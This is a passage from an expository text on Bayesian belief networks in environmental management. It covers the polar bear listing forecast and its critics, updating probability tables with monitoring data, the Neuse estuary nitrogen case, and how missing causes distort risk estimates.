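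A network can also estimate the overall risk correctly and still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose fish die in 30 percent of summers with low oxygen and 12.5 percent of the others, instead of the network's 50 and 5 percent. The overall risk is still 17.3 percent, as the network estimated. But stopping the runoff would lower the risk by only 2.2 points, worth about $22,000, so spending $40,000 on it would be a mistake. The defence therefore replaces one test with another that is usually harder, because it requires evidence about the effects of intervening.

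The phosphorus networks don't pass that test yet. The Scottish network predicted that better septic tanks would raise the chance of good status by 8 percent and that using less fertiliser would raise it by 5 percent. In five of the seven catchments, its error for current conditions was larger than either of these gains. The errors may cancel when we compare two scenarios, but only measurements before and after such a change could show that they do. In Dunleer, the estimate for current conditions matters in itself, because a manager who believes that the river meets the phosphorus standard almost half the time, when it almost never does, may well send the money to another river.

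Even the well-tested New Zealand network has this problem. Local and regional government had set aside NZ$30 million to clean up the Manawatu, focusing largely on nutrients from farms. The network's results suggested that improving habitat could be just as effective as reducing nutrients. But the data include hardly any streams with a lot of pasture and little nitrogen, the kind the clean-up is meant to create. Death and colleagues acknowledge this. The 300 held-out sites came from the same rivers, so testing the network on them could not check this result either.

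A network can still help people reason. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* describes an early network that modelled disease in orchards. An expert wrote eight typical scenarios to test it, and in some of them the network valued fungicide treatment much lower than the expert did. After going through the network's reasoning in detail, the expert decided, without any field data, that the network was right. The exercise was useful because it showed the expert that an intuition didn't follow from the other judgements in the model, but it couldn't show whether those judgements were true. Such exercises also work best on familiar cases, because, as *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* notes, experts may have difficulty judging how a network behaves in unusual ones.

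If networks are to be judged by their usefulness, modellers should present evidence that they are used, but there is little. Kaikkonen and colleagues found reports of current use in only 2 of the 72 papers they analysed. The true number is probably higher, since their review left out government reports and relied on what each paper reported when it was published. Showing that networks improve decisions would also require comparing similar decisions made with and without one, or recording what managers expected from each measure and what happened afterwards. Modellers are most likely to appeal to usefulness when they can't check predictions, as with forecasts decades ahead or events that have never happened. In those cases, records of expected and actual results are also hardest to obtain.

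## The polar bear network and its critics

One ecological network contributed to a major legal decision long before anyone could test its forecasts. In 2007 the US Fish and Wildlife Service was deciding whether to list polar bears as threatened. A species counts as threatened if it is likely to be in danger of extinction, in all or a significant part of its range, within the foreseeable future, which the Service took to mean 45 years. Polar bears were not scarce, so the case for listing them depended on a forecast.

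Dirk Kempthorne, then Secretary of the Interior, had given the Service and the US Geological Survey about a year to learn more, according to a USGS news release. The Survey's team produced nine reports. One of them, *Forecasting the Range-wide Status of Polar Bears at Selected Times* (Amstrup, Marcot and Douglas, 2007), presented a Bayesian network of the threats to polar bears. The same three researchers published the network in a scientific volume a year later, in *A Bayesian Network Modeling Approach to Forecasting the 21st Century Worldwide Status* (2008), and added a forecast for the 2020s.

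### One expert and 1,667 probabilities

The network divides the bears' range into four regions by how the sea ice behaves. In the seasonal ice region, which includes Hudson Bay, the ice melts completely every summer and the bears go hungry on land. In the divergent region, which runs from Alaska past Russia to the Barents Sea, ice forms near the coast and drifts away. In the convergent region, off northern Greenland and north-western Canada, drifting ice collects. The archipelago region covers the channels between Canada's Arctic islands, much of which used to stay frozen all year.

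Three of the inputs describe ice over the shallow waters where bears hunt seals: how much there is, how many months it is absent, and how far it retreats. The team took future values for these from ten climate models, all run on a "business as usual" emissions scenario. They chose these ten from a group of 20 because the models' simulations of past September ice came within 20 percent of the observed average. The other inputs include hunting, disease, pollution, shipping, oil drilling and the supply of seals. Amstrup, a polar bear biologist, judged which state each would be in for every region and decade.

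Amstrup also drew the structure and supplied the probability tables, while Marcot, an ecologist who had helped write the 2006 guidelines for such networks, asked the questions. The finished network had 38 nodes, 44 arrows and 1,667 conditional probabilities. Amstrup and colleagues wrote in the 2007 report that they had time to consult only one expert, and they called the network a prototype. A panel using the IDEA protocol at 20 questions a day would have needed 84 days if each probability were a separate question.

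The network's two developers checked it by running it forwards and backwards and judging whether the results were plausible. They set its probability tables so that it responded to changes in ice as real populations had, or as most polar bear biologists expected them to. This is a reasonable way to record an expert's beliefs, but because the developers used past observations to set the tables, the network's agreement with those observations can't also count as validation.

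### What the network forecast

The network gives probabilities for five outcomes in each region: a population larger than now, the same, smaller, rare or extinct. "Extinct" includes populations so small that they are close to disappearing or no longer matter to the ecosystem. The table shows the probability of the "extinct" outcome when the ice inputs are averaged across the ten climate models.

| Region | Bears (rough estimate) | 2020–2029 | 2045–2054 | 2070–2079 | 2090–2099 |
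|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ice | 7,500 | 48 percent | 77 percent | 88 percent | 88 percent |
| Divergent | 8,500 | 45 percent | 80 percent | 87 percent | 84 percent |
| Convergent | 2,400 | 8 percent | 35 percent | 76 percent | 77 percent |
| Archipelago | 5,000 | 11 percent | 11 percent | 37 percent | 41 percent |

The widely quoted forecast that two-thirds of the world's polar bears would be lost by mid-century comes from the seasonal ice and divergent regions, which held about that share of the population. The forecast treats the most probable outcome in each region as certain. Weighting each region's bears by its probability of extinction gives an expected loss of 60 percent, which is close to the forecast. But the forecast leaves out the uncertainty. If the two regions' outcomes were independent, the chance of losing both populations would be 62 percent.

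The results for the present show how rough the probabilities are. The team also ran the network for 1996–2006, the period against which all outcomes are measured, so a perfect model would give "same as now" a probability of 100 percent. In the seasonal ice region, the network gave "same as now" 44 percent and extinction 7 percent. In the archipelago, it gave "same as now" 29 percent and "larger" 69 percent. Errors like these can't explain a rise in the probability of extinction from 7 to 77 percent, but they are a good reason to ignore differences of a few percentage points.

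The ice nodes also had only a few broad states. In the seasonal ice region, the climate models with the most and the least ice gave the same probabilities to two decimal places for 2020–2029, presumably because their ice values fell into the same states. Someone comparing the two runs could conclude that the choice of climate model didn't matter.

Amstrup and colleagues told readers to rely on the general direction and size of the results rather than the exact probabilities, which had no error bars. They classed the network as an alpha model, the first stage in the 2006 guidelines.

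### What the sensitivity tests varied

Because one person had filled in the tables, the team tested how robust the results were. Ice had by far the most influence. Two inputs, the amount of the bears' hunting habitat and the number of months without it, accounted for 58 percent of the total reduction in uncertainty about the outcome that the inputs could provide. Hunting by people ranked fifth.

They then made every input except ice completely uncertain. Even with the most ice that any climate model projected, the broad pattern of extinction risk didn't change in any region. In another test, they kept hunting, pollution and other human pressures at current levels or reduced them. In the seasonal ice and divergent regions, extinction was then no longer the most probable outcome in the 2020s, but it still was by mid-century. The mid-century forecast therefore depended mainly on ice, while the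 forecast for the 2020s also depended on Amstrup's judgement that other pressures would get worse.

All these tests changed the inputs but not Amstrup's tables, which turned a projected loss of ice into a projected loss of bears. For the divergent region, the climate models projected about two more months a year without ice over the hunting grounds by mid-century. The tables class a change of that size as a major restriction of habitat. Bears are then likely to disappear from the region, which in turn makes "extinct" the most probable overall outcome.

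Amstrup and colleagues argued that other experts were unlikely to fill in the network's tables differently enough to change the outcome. The evidence that polar bears depend on sea ice is strong. They hunt seals from it, and food on land is too poor or too scarce to support many animals of their size. But experts who agree that bears need ice could still disagree about how many extra months without it a population can survive. Amstrup and colleagues also assumed that food would decline along with the ice, although they conceded that more productive waters might feed bears better for a while. They could have tested their claim directly by having a second expert fill in the most influential tables independently.

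The 2007 report also included a forecast from a simpler model, which assumed that the number of bears a region can support falls in proportion to its average yearly ice. It projected a much smaller worldwide decline of 17 percent by mid-century. Amstrup and colleagues considered this optimistic because the model left out the length of the summer fast and every pressure other than ice. Those omissions are a good reason to expect a decline larger than 17 percent, but they don't show how much larger.

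### The listing and the courts

U.S. Interior Secretary Dirk Kempthorne listed the polar bear as threatened in May 2008, after reviewing the network and other evidence. No other experts had yet revised the network's probability tables. The State of Alaska and hunting groups sued to overturn the listing, while an environmental group argued that the bear should have been listed as endangered, a stronger status.

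A federal district court in Washington upheld the listing in 2011. The Fish and Wildlife Service had acknowledged the network's limitations and said it used the results only to confirm the general direction and size of a decline that other evidence already suggested. The court accepted this limited use. An appeals court affirmed the decision in March 2013, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

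The judges decided whether the agency had acted reasonably on the best available data, not whether the forecast was accurate, so the rulings are not evidence for the network's probabilities. They do show that a preliminary model can legitimately support a decision that depends only on the direction of the predicted change. A regulator who allowed an AI system because its estimated risk was below 1 in 10,000 could not use the same defence, because that decision would depend on the number.

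### An audit against 140 principles

The best-known criticism of the forecasts came from Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008), in *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*. Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, had led a project to collect forecasting principles from fields such as economics, medicine and management. Alaska hired the three as consultants in September 2007 to assess the government's forecasts and paid them $9,998. They disclosed this and said that nobody funded their later work on the paper. The government's forecasts also had an institutional sponsor, since the department making the listing decision had requested them from its own research agency.

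Armstrong and colleagues judged 116 of the 140 principles relevant to the network report. They rated the report as properly applying 17, contravening 41 and apparently contravening 32, and found too little information to rate the other 26. Their main finding was that the report properly applied 15 percent of the relevant principles. The share is 19 percent if the 26 unrated principles are excluded.

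Neither percentage is a good measure of how bad the forecast was, because the list counts some faults several times. Relying on a single expert breaks the principles on using varied experts, enough experts and several forecasters, and it also leads to failures under the principles on combining forecasts. Eleven of the 41 contraventions concern the assessment of uncertainty. Some ratings are also hard to defend. The audit marks the report down for failing to list possible outcomes and assess their likelihoods, even though the network gives a probability for each of five outcomes.

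The auditors did the rating themselves and resolved their differences over three rounds. They acknowledged that many ratings were subjective and asked the government scientists to correct any errors. Amstrup replied that the team would not comment on the draft, but that the journal could use its members as referees. This was a missed chance to settle the factual disputes before publication.

### Which criticisms held

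Amstrup and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"* (2009). Hal Caswell, a biologist who worked on the rebuttal and two of the government reports, said in Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Polar Bear-Climate Connection Supported by New Study* (2009) that they had gone through the criticisms point by point. He called the forecasting principles too ambiguous and subjective for auditing scientific work. *Bear necessities*, a blog post that sides with the rebuttal, quotes the rebuttal's conclusion that the audit was wrong or misleading "on every major point".

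Armstrong and colleagues were right to criticise the network's reliance on a single expert. They argued that its formulas only restated one person's unaided judgement, and that such judgements predict poorly in complex situations. They cited Philip Tetlock's study of more than 82,000 forecasts by 284 political and economic commentators, who did little better than non-experts. A biologist who has studied an animal's feeding habits may have better evidence than a political commentator, so Tetlock's result doesn't make Amstrup's forecast worthless. But consulting several experts through a structured protocol would have shown how much the forecast depended on the choice of expert. The government team had already admitted this weakness and recommended consulting more experts.

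The audit was also right that no one had measured the error in the probabilities. It reported finding no evidence in the nine reports that anyone had validated their forecasting methods. Sensitivity tests could not substitute for that validation.

The audit's case against the climate models was much weaker, and most of its argument depended on that case. Armstrong and colleagues expected bear numbers to keep rising modestly in the near future, because the hunting restrictions that seemed to have caused the recent rise were still in place. For the long term they recommended forecasting no change, because the situation was uncertain and past long-term trends were inconsistent. By their own account, a forecaster should follow a trend only if there is no strong reason to expect it to change, and melting ice is such a reason if the ice really will melt. The auditors relied on an earlier audit,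 by two of them, that scored climate models against the same forecasting principles. The rebuttal cited physical evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet and that climate models give valid estimates of the response, and a checklist drawn largely from other fields can't outweigh that evidence.

The audit made a more interesting argument about adaptation. Polar bears probably survived a period around 125,000 years ago when the Arctic had less summer ice than today. This shows that some bears can survive somewhere in a warm Arctic. The network also forecast this, giving the archipelago's bears a better than even chance of lasting the century. It doesn't show that bears would survive in Hudson Bay or how quickly they could adapt, which nobody could test in 2008.

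The auditors had little evidence for their charge of political bias. They pointed to the heading on each report, which described the work as science "to support" the listing decision, but the phrase could simply mean that the work was meant to inform the decision. They also said the reports made recommendations about listing. The rebuttal denied this, distinguishing ecological forecasts from policy advice.

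### Later versions of the network

The original forecasts assumed that emissions would continue as usual. In *Greenhouse gas mitigation can reduce sea-ice loss and increase polar bear persistence*, Amstrup, DeWeaver and colleagues (2010) examined what would happen if emissions fell. In the climate models, the loss of ice habitat roughly followed the rise in temperature, with no tipping point beyond which the remaining summer ice would inevitably disappear. When they entered the ice projections for lower emissions into the network, the bears' prospects improved. The 2007 forecast had therefore described one possible future, and public discussion that left out the emissions scenario made that future sound more inevitable than it was.

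Atwood, Marcot and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting the relative influence of environmental and anthropogenic stressors on polar bears*, built a second-generation network to compare the threats. Its worst outcome was a greatly decreased population rather than extinction, so its probabilities aren't directly comparable with those of 2008. Sea ice was still the strongest influence, followed closely by the availability of marine prey. The harm became more pronounced once the ice-free summer exceeded four months, which could happen in most of the Arctic basin after mid-century unless emissions fall promptly. Managing other pressures, such as hunting, might slow the decline, but stopping the loss of ice would still be necessary. They recommended holding warming to 2 degrees or less.

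*Incremental evolution of modeling a prognosis for polar bears* (Marcot, Atwood and colleagues, 2023) presented a third version of the network, which used newer climate models, recent research on bears and three emissions scenarios. The probability of decline again grew throughout the century, by an amount that depended on emissions, and was highest in the divergent region.

The revisions followed much of the original advice. The team grew from three authors to seven in 2016, and new evidence replaced old inputs. But Amstrup, Marcot and Douglas co-wrote all three versions. Agreement between the versions shows that the conclusion held with new ice projections, a different set of outcomes and some new co-authors. It would be stronger evidence if a team with no connection to the first network had chosen its own links between variables and reached the same result.

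### The forecasts and the bears so far

Of the four forecast periods, only 2020–2029 has begun, and it has three years left. For that decade, the 2008 network gave a 70 percent probability that bears would be rare (roughly, at less than half their earlier density) or extinct in the seasonal ice region, and the same probability for the divergent region. It gave a 4 percent probability that numbers would hold steady or grow in the seasonal ice region, and 3 percent in the divergent region.

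In Hudson Bay, it has been hard to tell which outcome has occurred. When a new aerial survey of the western population seemed to contradict the predictions of decline, Amstrup told Carbon Brief in 2012 that earlier counts had used a different method and covered a different area, and that repeating the survey would reveal the trend. Later surveys did show a decline, from about 950 bears in 2011 to 840 in 2016 and 620 in 2021. But between 2016 and 2021 the estimate for southern Hudson Bay rose from about 780 to 1,120, so the combined total barely changed, and some bears may have moved between the two areas.

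Population trends also vary within the divergent region. The southern Beaufort Sea population fell from roughly 1,500 bears in the mid-2000s to 900 in 2010. In the Chukchi Sea, researchers estimated almost 3,000 bears in 2016 and found them in good condition. Surveys of the Norwegian part of the Barents Sea haven't shown a clear decline. There is no reliable trend for the Kara and Laptev seas, off Siberia, and the 2008 forecast had to use an assumed figure of 1,000 bears for the Kara Sea.

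Bears survive in both regions, and the surveys don't suggest that either region as a whole has lost more than half of them. Unless numbers collapse before 2030, the network will have assigned a probability of only about 30 percent to what happened in each region. That suggests it was too pessimistic about the near term, but two forecasts from the same tables are a small sample. The audit's alternative, a modest near-term rise, doesn't fit the southern Beaufort Sea either.

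The ice has also declined less sharply than the government team expected. Amstrup and colleagues argued in 2008 that their forecast might be too cautious, because September 2007 had less ice than half of their climate models projected for mid-century. From 2008 to 2025, however, only 2012 and 2020 had a lower September minimum than 2007. The long-term decline is real, but the team gave too much weight to one extreme year.

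The forecasts that mattered for the listing concern 2045–2054, and they will be hard to score even then. They assumed a particular emissions path, so if emissions follow a different one, the bears' survival won't show that the network was wrong. A fairer test would enter satellite measurements of sea ice into the network and check whether the bears responded as Amstrup's tables predict. That test could be run before mid-century, but it needs repeated counts made by the same method over the same area, and much of the Russian Arctic has none.

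## Updating networks with monitoring data and the Neuse estuary case

Entering satellite measurements of sea ice into the polar bear network would change its forecast for one decade but not Amstrup's probability tables. If bear counts then disagreed with the forecast, someone would have to decide whether to change the tables, and by how much. Modellers use "updating" for both entering data and revising the tables, but only revising the tables can correct errors in the network itself.

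### How much a judgement weighs against data

An observation changes the probabilities a network calculates for the case at hand. When a manager measures low oxygen in the bay, the probability of a fish kill that summer rises from 0.173 to 0.5. In an example from Kenneth Reckhow, a water quality modeller, the probability of a severe algal bloom is 0.37 if the spring was wet and summer river flow is low. It is 0.159 if we know only that the spring nitrogen concentration was below 1.4 milligrams per litre. These observations don't change the network's probability tables, so the forecaster starts from the same tables the next year.

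Revising a table changes the forecast for every later case. The simplest method is the one the Goulburn modellers used, which counts the expert's judgement as past observations:

new probability = (w × p + k) / (w + n)

Here p is the expert's probability, w is the number of observations the expert's judgement counts as, and k is the number of events in n new cases. Suppose an expert gives a fish kill a probability of 0.5 when oxygen is low, and fish kills then occur in only four of the next 20 summers with low oxygen.

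| Worth of the judgement | Calculation | New probability | Low-oxygen summers needed to reach 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 observations | (5 + 4) / (10 + 20) | 0.30 | 50 |
| 100 observations | (50 + 4) / (100 + 20) | 0.45 | 500 |

The last column assumes that kills keep occurring in a fifth of these summers. Oxygen is low in only 27 percent of summers, so observing 50 low-oxygen summers in a single bay would take about 180 years, and observing 500 would take about 1,800. The weight therefore determines whether monitoring data can noticeably change the network's estimates within a human lifetime, and the modeller has to choose it before seeing the data.

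A modeller can choose the weight by asking the expert for a range. With the beta distribution, the usual curve for an uncertain probability, a judgement of 0.5 given the weight of 10 observations has a 90 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.75. With the weight of 100 observations, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.58. Halving the width of the interval roughly quadruples the weight. Experts' intervals are usually too narrow, so a modeller who uses them unadjusted will build a network that updates too slowly.

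The formula also hides conflicts between the expert and the data. If the judgement deserved a weight of 100, there would have been only about a 1 percent chance of four or fewer kills in 20 summers. At a weight of 10, the chance would have been 7 percent. A modeller who sees a result as unlikely as 1 percent should find out what went wrong before settling on 0.45. Perhaps the expert defined a fish kill differently.

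### Incomplete records and changing systems

Monitoring records usually have gaps. Suppose a team measured oxygen in 40 summers. It was low in 20 of them, with four kills, and adequate in the other 20, with one kill. In a further 20 summers, people recorded six kills but nobody measured oxygen. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation can use these incomplete records:

1. Estimate the tables from the complete records. Low oxygen has a probability of 0.5, and a kill has a probability of 0.20 when oxygen is low and 0.05 when it is adequate.
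2. Use these numbers to divide up the incomplete records. By Bayes' rule, oxygen was low with probability 0.8 in a summer with a kill and 0.46 in a summer without one. The six kills therefore count as 4.8 with low oxygen and 1.2 with adequate oxygen, and the 14 summers without kills count as 6.4 and 7.6.
3. Recalculate the tables from the real and fractional counts together. The probability of a kill is now 8.8 / 31.2 = 0.28 when oxygen is low and 2.2 / 28.8 = 0.08 when it is adequate.
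4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In this example, the values stop changing after one round. A network with many gaps can take many rounds, and the result may depend on the starting values.

Including summers without oxygen measurements raised the probability of a fish kill under low oxygen from 0.20 to 0.28. This increase is reasonable only if kills coincided with low oxygen as often in those summers as in the others. If the team skipped sampling in stormy summers, when wind mixes air into the water, the algorithm would wrongly attribute kills with other causes to low oxygen.

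Old records can also mislead if the system has changed. Suppose the 0.5 came from 100 real summers with low oxygen, and engineers then cut a channel that lets fish escape. The true probability falls to 0.20, and the next 20 low-oxygen summers again bring four kills. Counting all the records equally gives 0.45, far above the true 0.20. A modeller can instead multiply the old counts by a fixed factor before adding each new summer. The estimate would then average about 0.37 with a factor of 0.9, or about 0.26 with a factor of 0.8.

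Faster forgetting makes the estimate less stable. With a factor of 0.8, the records never carry more weight than five summers of data, so one kill would raise an estimate of 0.20 to 0.36. No factor gives both a quick response and a steady estimate. Anyone who updates a model of AI misuse from incident reports has the same problem, because the older incidents involved weaker systems.

All these methods revise numbers and leave the arrows alone, so they could not have repaired the Irish phosphorus network.

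### A network for the Neuse estuary

The Neuse River flows past Raleigh, North Carolina, to a shallow estuary where millions of fish died in 1995. Nitrogen from sewage, farms and towns feeds algae there, which leads to low oxygen, as in the fish-kill network. Federal law required the state to set a total maximum daily load, which is the most nitrogen the estuary can receive and still meet its water quality standards. The relevant standard was 40 micrograms per litre of chlorophyll a, a pigment that indicates the amount of algae. Federal guidance allowed no more than 10 percent of samples to exceed that level.

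North Carolina set its nitrogen target for the Neuse estuary before it had a model of the estuary. At a workshop in January 1996, scientists agreed that a 30 percent cut in nitrogen was a good goal, and the legislature wrote it into law that year. According to the 1999 plan on the website of the N.C. Department of Environmental Quality, no fully calibrated model existed to check the figure. Some people who commented on the plan wanted a cut of 50 percent.

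Borsuk, Stow and Reckhow (2002), in *An integrated approach to TMDL development for the Neuse River estuary*, described a Bayesian network that could test the target. They worked out with local people which outcomes mattered, then traced the causes back to nitrogen in the river. They used whatever evidence was available to build a separate submodel for each link.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| River nitrogen, river flow and temperature to algae | Regression on about five years of monitoring |
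| Algae and temperature to carbon production | The same period, at 11 sites in the estuary |
| Carbon production to oxygen use in the sediment | Data from 34 estuaries and coastal zones |
| Oxygen use and still water to low oxygen | Simple process model fitted to field data |
| Low oxygen, fish health and wind to fish kills | Judgement of two fisheries researchers |
| Low oxygen to clam survival | Judgement of two marine biologists |

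Borsuk and colleagues looked at other estuaries because carbon production in the Neuse had never been as low as it might become after a large cut in nitrogen. This is a good solution to a common problem, since managers usually want forecasts for conditions their own records don't cover. The approach assumes that the Neuse would behave somewhat like the other estuaries.

The questions to the fisheries researchers were also well designed. The researchers had to estimate how likely a fish kill was under stated conditions of wind, oxygen and fish health, but not how often those conditions occurred. Weather records supplied the frequency of the wind conditions, and the rest of the network supplied the frequency of the oxygen conditions.

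The network did not clearly support the 30 percent target. Without a cut in nitrogen, chlorophyll would most likely exceed the standard on more than 10 percent of days in the middle of the estuary. The median forecast came close to 10 percent only when nitrogen fell by 45 percent. That cut would give managers about an even chance of meeting the standard, and more confidence would have required a larger one. Borsuk and colleagues left the choice of confidence level to officials, and argued that modellers usually make that choice for them by building in cautious assumptions.

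The network predicted that cutting nitrogen would hardly change the number of fish kills. With no cut, it predicted between 5 and 20 kills per decade of more than 1,000 fish each. Carbon production declined as nitrogen fell, but the effect weakened along the causal chain, and the number of summer days with low oxygen barely changed. Some of this weakening may be real, since wind and still water also control oxygen. But the public cared more about fish kills than chlorophyll, and the fish kill forecast depended on the judgement of two people.

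The state kept its 30 percent target. Roessler (2002), in *A Multiple Model Approach for Determining the Phase II Total Nitrogen TMDL*, reports that officials used the network, two mechanistic models and an analysis of nitrogen in the river. The officials acknowledged substantial uncertainty and said they might change the target later. The federal government approved the target in March 2002. Borsuk and colleagues' paper is dated October 2002, so the officials may not have seen the 45 percent figure in this form.

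### The network against two mechanistic models

The mechanistic models simulate how water, nutrients and algae move and react. One divides the estuary along its length and by depth, and the other also divides it from bank to bank. In *Comparison of Estuarine water quality models for total maximum daily load development* (2003), Stow and colleagues tested all three calibrated models on chlorophyll measurements from 2000. They used six measures of accuracy and also checked how well each model predicted the frequency of readings above 40 micrograms.

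None of the models predicted chlorophyll particularly well. The two simulations that represented the physics in more detail were no more accurate than the network, even though scientists had studied the Neuse closely and had plenty of data. The comparison covers only one year in one estuary, so it can't establish a general ranking of the models.

The models still had different uses. Reckhow, in *Multiple Water Quality Models to Inform TMDL Decision Making*, points out that the network couldn't match the mechanistic models' resolution in space and time, but it could estimate the uncertainty in its predictions and extend the forecast to fish and shellfish. The models' equal accuracy on chlorophyll doesn't show how good the fish and shellfish forecasts were, because the test didn't cover them.

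### What happened to the nitrogen

Rain makes it hard to tell whether pollution controls are working, because a wet year washes more nitrogen into the river even if farmers and cities change nothing. In 2012, Lebo and colleagues accounted for this by sorting measurements into low, middle and high river flows and comparing each group before and after the rules. AquAeTer's *Evaluating Effectiveness of Management Actions for the Neuse River Basin* (2016) summarises their results, which run to 2009. Nitrate had fallen throughout the basin, most sharply just downstream of Raleigh, but the combined measure of ammonia and organic nitrogen had risen at several stations, particularly at high flows.

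AquAeTer extended the analysis to 2015. At Clayton, in the upper basin, flow-adjusted total nitrogen after the rules was 1 to 27 percent lower than in 1991–1995, depending on the years compared. At Streets Ferry, where the estuary begins, it ranged from 13 percent lower to 2 percent higher, and no station reached a 30 percent reduction.

According to the N.C. Division of Water Resources' draft *20-Year Neuse and Tar-Pamlico Nutrient Management Strategy Retrospective* (2023), flow-adjusted nitrogen at Fort Barnwell fell by about 20 percent by 2002, but then gradually rose and has been slightly above its 1991–1995 level since 2013. Without the flow adjustment, the river was carrying 38 percent more nitrogen than in 1991–1995. The estuary remains roughly as impaired as it was when the rules began.

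Someone who checked only the first few years would have reached a much more optimistic conclusion. *Assessing TMDL effectiveness using flow-adjusted concentrations* found recent reductions in nutrients entering the estuary, which was correct for the period it covered.

### Why the estuary did not recover

The network estimated what would happen to the estuary if nitrogen in the river fell by a given amount, but it had no nodes for whether the rules would achieve that reduction. The river never had a lasting 30 percent cut in nitrogen. The network predicted that, without a cut, the estuary would probably keep violating the standard. The continued impairment is consistent with that prediction but isn't strong evidence for the network, since a forecast of no change would have done as well.

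The causes are mostly upstream. The N.C. Division of Water Resources attributes the progress largely to sewage works and other sites that discharge through a pipe. Nitrogen from developed land appears to have risen substantially and may have doubled, while nitrogen from cropland doesn't seem to have fallen much. Poultry waste, which state law largely exempts from regulation, may be another important source of organic nitrogen.

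Paerl (2019) compared 25 years of monitoring in the estuary with a 120-year record of tropical cyclones and concluded that the amount and intensity of rain from these storms were shifting in the region. Researchers cited in the state's draft found that the storms wash stored organic matter out of wetlands and increase the nitrogen reaching the estuary. The available analyses don't separate this effect from those of development and farming, so we can't say how much of the missing reduction each one explains.

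Some simplifications in the network could still matter. To represent a 30 percent cut, Borsuk and colleagues lowered every nitrogen concentration by 30 percent, whatever the river flow. The real reductions came mostly at low flows, with little change or even increases at high flows. The network also used total nitrogen as its input, which treats organic nitrogen and nitrate alike. According to Lebo, quoted in the 1999 plan, much organic nitrogen breaks down too slowly to feed algae while it is in the estuary. If so, the same amount of total nitrogen may no longer have the effect on algae that it had in the 1990s.

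Borsuk and colleagues also left out nitrogen from the air and groundwater, because the state's limit covered only the river. This made sense for a legal decision, but it could have caused errors in the network's predictions of how the estuary would respond to a nitrogen cut. The monitoring data can't show whether it did, because no lasting cut took place.

The test on data from 2000 did show errors in the numbers, but the sources don't support blaming those errors for the state of the estuary. A fairer test would enter the measured nitrogen, flow and temperature of each later year into the 2002 network and compare its chlorophyll forecasts with the samples. Alameddine (2011) took a related approach in *Assessing the effectiveness of the Neuse nitrogen TMDL program*, building a new network for the upper estuary rather than revising the old tables. The study used an algorithm to learn the network's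 arrows, then compared the network with the earlier models to see whether the influence of nutrients and physical conditions had changed. This approach can detect a change in structure, which adding counts to the old tables would miss.

### Planning to revise

The Neuse modellers had expected their predictions to be wrong. In *Nitrogen TMDL Development in the Neuse River Watershed*, Stow, Borsuk and Reckhow argued for adaptive management, in which managers treat each action as an experiment, monitor the result, update the model and adjust the action. They proposed using Bayes' rule to update the network's existing probability distributions with the new data. They knew of no case in the water quality literature where anyone had done this rigorously, and hoped the Neuse would be the first.

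The state collected the data but was slow to act on them. It did not require a comprehensive evaluation of the strategy until it revised the rules in 2020, more than twenty years after they began. The resulting draft suggests reassessing how much nitrogen the estuary can take. As of September 2026, the N.C. Department of Environmental Quality's *Neuse Nutrient Strategy* page still described that review as a draft under revision. Flow-adjusted nitrogen had been rising since about 2002, so a fixed review every five years would have given managers reason to investigate the increase earlier.

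The Northwest Forest Plan, which covers 24 million acres of public land in the Pacific Northwest, had such a schedule. It gave special protection to 403 rare or little-known species of old forests, including fungi, lichens, molluscs and vertebrates. *Characterizing Species at Risk II* (Marcot, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2006) describes the networks that helped officials review these species every year. Specialists first identified the species with substantial new information and entered that information into the networks. A panel of four managers and four resource specialists then discussed the results and voted in several stages, anonymously at the end, on how much protection to recommend. Decision makers made the final decision, and the completed networks went into the public record.

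Suppose a snail meets the basic criteria for protection, there are enough data to judge its needs, and surveys for it are practical. If the probability that it is rare rather than uncommon is 60 percent, the network assigns 60 percent to category A, which protects every known site, and 40 percent to category C, which protects only the high-priority ones. If new surveys find more snails and the probability that the species is rare falls to 20 percent, category C becomes more likely, at 80 percent.

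The probability tables in this example encode the plan's written guidelines as logical rules, so new evidence changes a species' category but not the tables. This makes the reviews consistent and easy to check. Marcot and colleagues concluded that the networks greatly helped the evaluations, though they had built the networks themselves. McCann and colleagues wanted to use new knowledge to test the guidelines as well. For the snail, that would mean following populations in categories A and C for years and checking whether the snails at unprotected sites survived.

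## Rival network structures and missing causes

Monitoring data can correct the probabilities in a network, but most updating methods don't change its arrows. A missing cause can therefore stay missing through years of updating, and its absence can distort the result far more than a wrong probability would.

### Five correct numbers and a wrong answer

Suppose an oil terminal has five safeguards, and a leak reaches the shore only if all of them fail. In past leaks, each safeguard failed half the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

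Now suppose that half of all leaks happen in rough seas, where each safeguard fails with probability 0.9, and half happen in calm seas, where each fails with probability 0.1. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but the probability that all five fail is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.30

A modeller who left out the state of the sea would get an answer too low by a factor of nine. Checking the five failure probabilities one by one wouldn't reveal the error, because all five are correct.

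Varying the failure probabilities wouldn't reveal the problem either. If every safeguard failed with probability 0.6, the independent model would put the risk at 0.08. It would reach 0.30 only if each safeguard failed with probability 0.78, which the records rule out. The missing cause also changes what the terminal should buy. A sixth safeguard of the same kind would halve the risk if failures were independent, but with the hidden cause it lowers the risk only from 0.30 to 0.27.

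Records of whole leaks would reveal the error. When one safeguard has failed, a second also fails 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the safeguards failed independently. A team that tests each safeguard separately, on different days, will not see this dependence.

Much of the technical work on uncertainty in Bayesian networks concerns the probabilities. Rohmer, for example, reviews many ways of handling uncertain probability tables, but assumes that the modeller has already decided where the arrows go.

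### Networks for variability and networks for knowledge

Sahlin and colleagues distinguish networks by what their probabilities mean. In an aleatory network, the probabilities are frequencies, such as the share of leaks that happen in rough seas. In an epistemic network, they are degrees of belief about a particular fact, such as whether a certain person has been exposed to a contaminant. A predictive network mixes the two into composite probabilities. Sahlin and colleagues accept these for forecasting but find them less useful for risk assessment.

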